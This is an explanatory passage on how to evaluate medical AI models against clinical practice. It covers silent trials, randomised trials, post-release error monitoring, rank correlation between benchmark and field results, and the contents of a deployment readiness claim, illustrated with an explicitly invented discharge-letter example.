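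Marking by professionals isn't necessarily more reliable. In GDPval, two human graders agreed 71 per cent of the time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a test of ten models on hospital cases, 30 of which were re-marked by a second panel of doctors. The two panels' marks correlated at only about 0.4 for diagnosis and 0.3 for safety. A jury of AI models agreed with the first panel more closely than the second panel did. That is a good reason to use AI markers for routine comparisons, but they may share the blind spots of the models they mark.

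### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system works on live cases while its answers stay hidden from the people making the decisions. A hospital might run a model on every new patient's record for three months, store its advice, and later have doctors compare that advice with what the clinicians did. A law firm could do the same with contracts that its junior lawyers are reviewing, and an engineering firm with designs in progress. The model's mistakes can't hurt anyone, and several models can work on the same cases.

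The main advantage of a silent trial over a benchmark is that the model gets the record as it stands at that moment, with results missing and notes half written. Benchmarks can overstate performance because clinicians have already cleaned up the cases, according to the medical journal JMIR. A silent trial would have exposed the main weakness of Epic's sepsis alarm, which did well on old records partly because it was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

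Suppose a model and the clinicians each assess 1,000 patients and disagree about 100 of them. Reviewers who don't know whose decision is whose prefer the model's in 60 cases and the clinician's in 40. If b and c are those two counts and n is the number of patients, the model's lead is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c)/n

This gives a lead of 2 percentage points with a margin of error of almost 2 points, so the model may be hardly better. The reviewers should look at what went wrong in the 40 cases. If five of them were emergencies that the model would have sent home, the hospital shouldn't use it to decide who goes home, despite its lead. They also need to check a sample of the 900 cases where the two agreed, because both could have been wrong.

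Silent trials can mislead when treatment changes the outcome. If the model predicts that a patient will get much worse, and her doctor happens to treat her in time, the correct warning will look like a false alarm in the record. A silent trial also can't show how people would respond to the advice. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, clinicians often didn't act on sound warnings. A chatbot that interviews patients can't be tested silently, because the patients have to answer it.

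### Randomised trials and monitoring

A randomised trial measures what happens when people use a system, including whether they notice its advice, trust it too much or ignore it. Trials give the best evidence of benefit, but they are slow. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It enrolled 92 doctors between November 2023 and April 2024, and a journal published the results in 2025. Even so, this was quick for a trial, because the doctors worked on five written cases and nobody had to wait to see how patients recovered. Mehandru and colleagues note that newer models had likewise replaced the version of OpenAI's o1 tested in the emergency department study by the time that study was published.

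Some findings from a trial, such as when clinicians ignore advice, will still apply after the model is replaced. A hospital can also save the cases from the trial and run each new model on them before switching.

An evaluation should compare models' answers case by case, not just their average scores. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that models with similar accuracy on two hard reasoning tests disagreed on 16 to 66 per cent of the questions, and even the leading models disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent. A new model with the same score as the old one could therefore make quite different mistakes, including dangerous ones that clinicians haven't learned to look for.

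Monitoring after release can catch some of these errors, but how quickly depends on how many people use the system. Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 1 to 2 per 1,000 cases. A hospital group would need to check roughly 9,000 cases to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A single clinic that sees 50 patients a day would take six months to reach that number, while 100 such clinics pooling their reports would take two days. These estimates assume that someone recognises every serious error, but a patient whom the system wrongly sends home may go to a different hospital without the clinic ever finding out.

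### Checking a benchmark against the field

Hospitals can't run a trial of every model, so it would help to know which cheap tests predict results in practice. The direct way to find out is to rank several models by their benchmark scores, rank them again by how well they do in the field, and compare the two lists. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is:

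ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a benchmark ranks ten models from 1st to 10th, and in the field the same models rank 3rd, 1st, 6th, 2nd, 8th, 4th, 5th, 10th, 7th and 9th. The squared differences add up to 44, so the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 264/990, or 0.73. That is significant at the 5 per cent level, which with ten models requires a ρ of about 0.65. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the benchmark could be an excellent guide or a poor one. With only five models, only identical rankings would be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study needs about 30 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

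Unreliable measurements make the true relationship even harder to see. The correlation a study can expect to find is roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the field measure)

If the true correlation is 0.8, the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the field measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will average about 0.54. A study with ten models would probably fail to detect the relationship.

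No published study seems to have compared a benchmark's ranking of models with the models' effects on patients or clients. According to Chen and colleagues' review of 56 medical benchmarks, Alaa and colleagues (2025) came closest, finding that models' benchmark scores correlated poorly with their performance in real clinical scenarios. By contrast, Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) found that the models that led on exam questions also led on real clinicians' queries. Both studies assessed the quality of answers, not what happened to patients.

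In ER-Reason, Mehandru and colleagues also gave the eight models all the evidence at once and had them choose from a list of diagnoses, much as an exam would. The models' rankings on this task had a correlation of only about 0.25 with their rankings on updating beliefs in stages. Claude 4.5 Thinking came first on the exam-style task and seventh on updating beliefs. However, with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

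Some studies check whether results carry over from one group of patients to another. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compares 30 models on two groups of cancer patients. On one of its five measures, Baichuan-M2-32B came first in both groups, with scores of 89.4 and 88.4. A benchmark must rank models consistently across groups to be useful, but one that does can still fail to predict which patients recover.

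Silent trials could provide the missing evidence. A hospital could run 30 models on the same 1,000 patients without showing clinicians the output, then check which benchmarks had ranked the models in the order of their performance on those patients. This would not measure how clinicians respond to the models' advice, but it would be a much better test of a benchmark than comparing it with other benchmarks.

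### What a readiness claim should state

"The model outperforms doctors" is too vague to be useful to a hospital. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher, told the Science Media Centre that diagnosing and planning treatment from written information is only a small part of most doctors' work. A useful claim names the task and the setting, describes who checks the work, and compares the system with whoever would otherwise do the job. It also reports the worst errors separately from the average and gives the uncertainty. Here is what a claim might look like for a system that drafts discharge letters, with invented results:

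| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Drafts discharge letters from the hospital's records, but doesn't choose treatments |
| Setting | Adult medical wards in two hospitals, in English |
| Supervision | The patient's own doctor checks each draft against the record, then signs it |
| Comparison group | First-year residents on the same wards |
| Worst errors | 3 of 600 drafts left out a change to a high-risk medicine, compared with 6 of 600 letters by residents |
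| Uncertainty | The system's true rate of such errors is probably between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent, so it may be no safer than the residents |

The claim would support using the system on those wards, where a doctor reads every letter. It wouldn't support sending letters unread, because 3 drafts in 600 could seriously harm someone if no doctor checked them. It also wouldn't support using the system on a children's ward, where doses depend on weight and the records look different.

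The claim should also name the model version and the test date. If the developer replaces the model, the hospital should at least rerun the 600 cases and look for new kinds of error before relying on the claim again.
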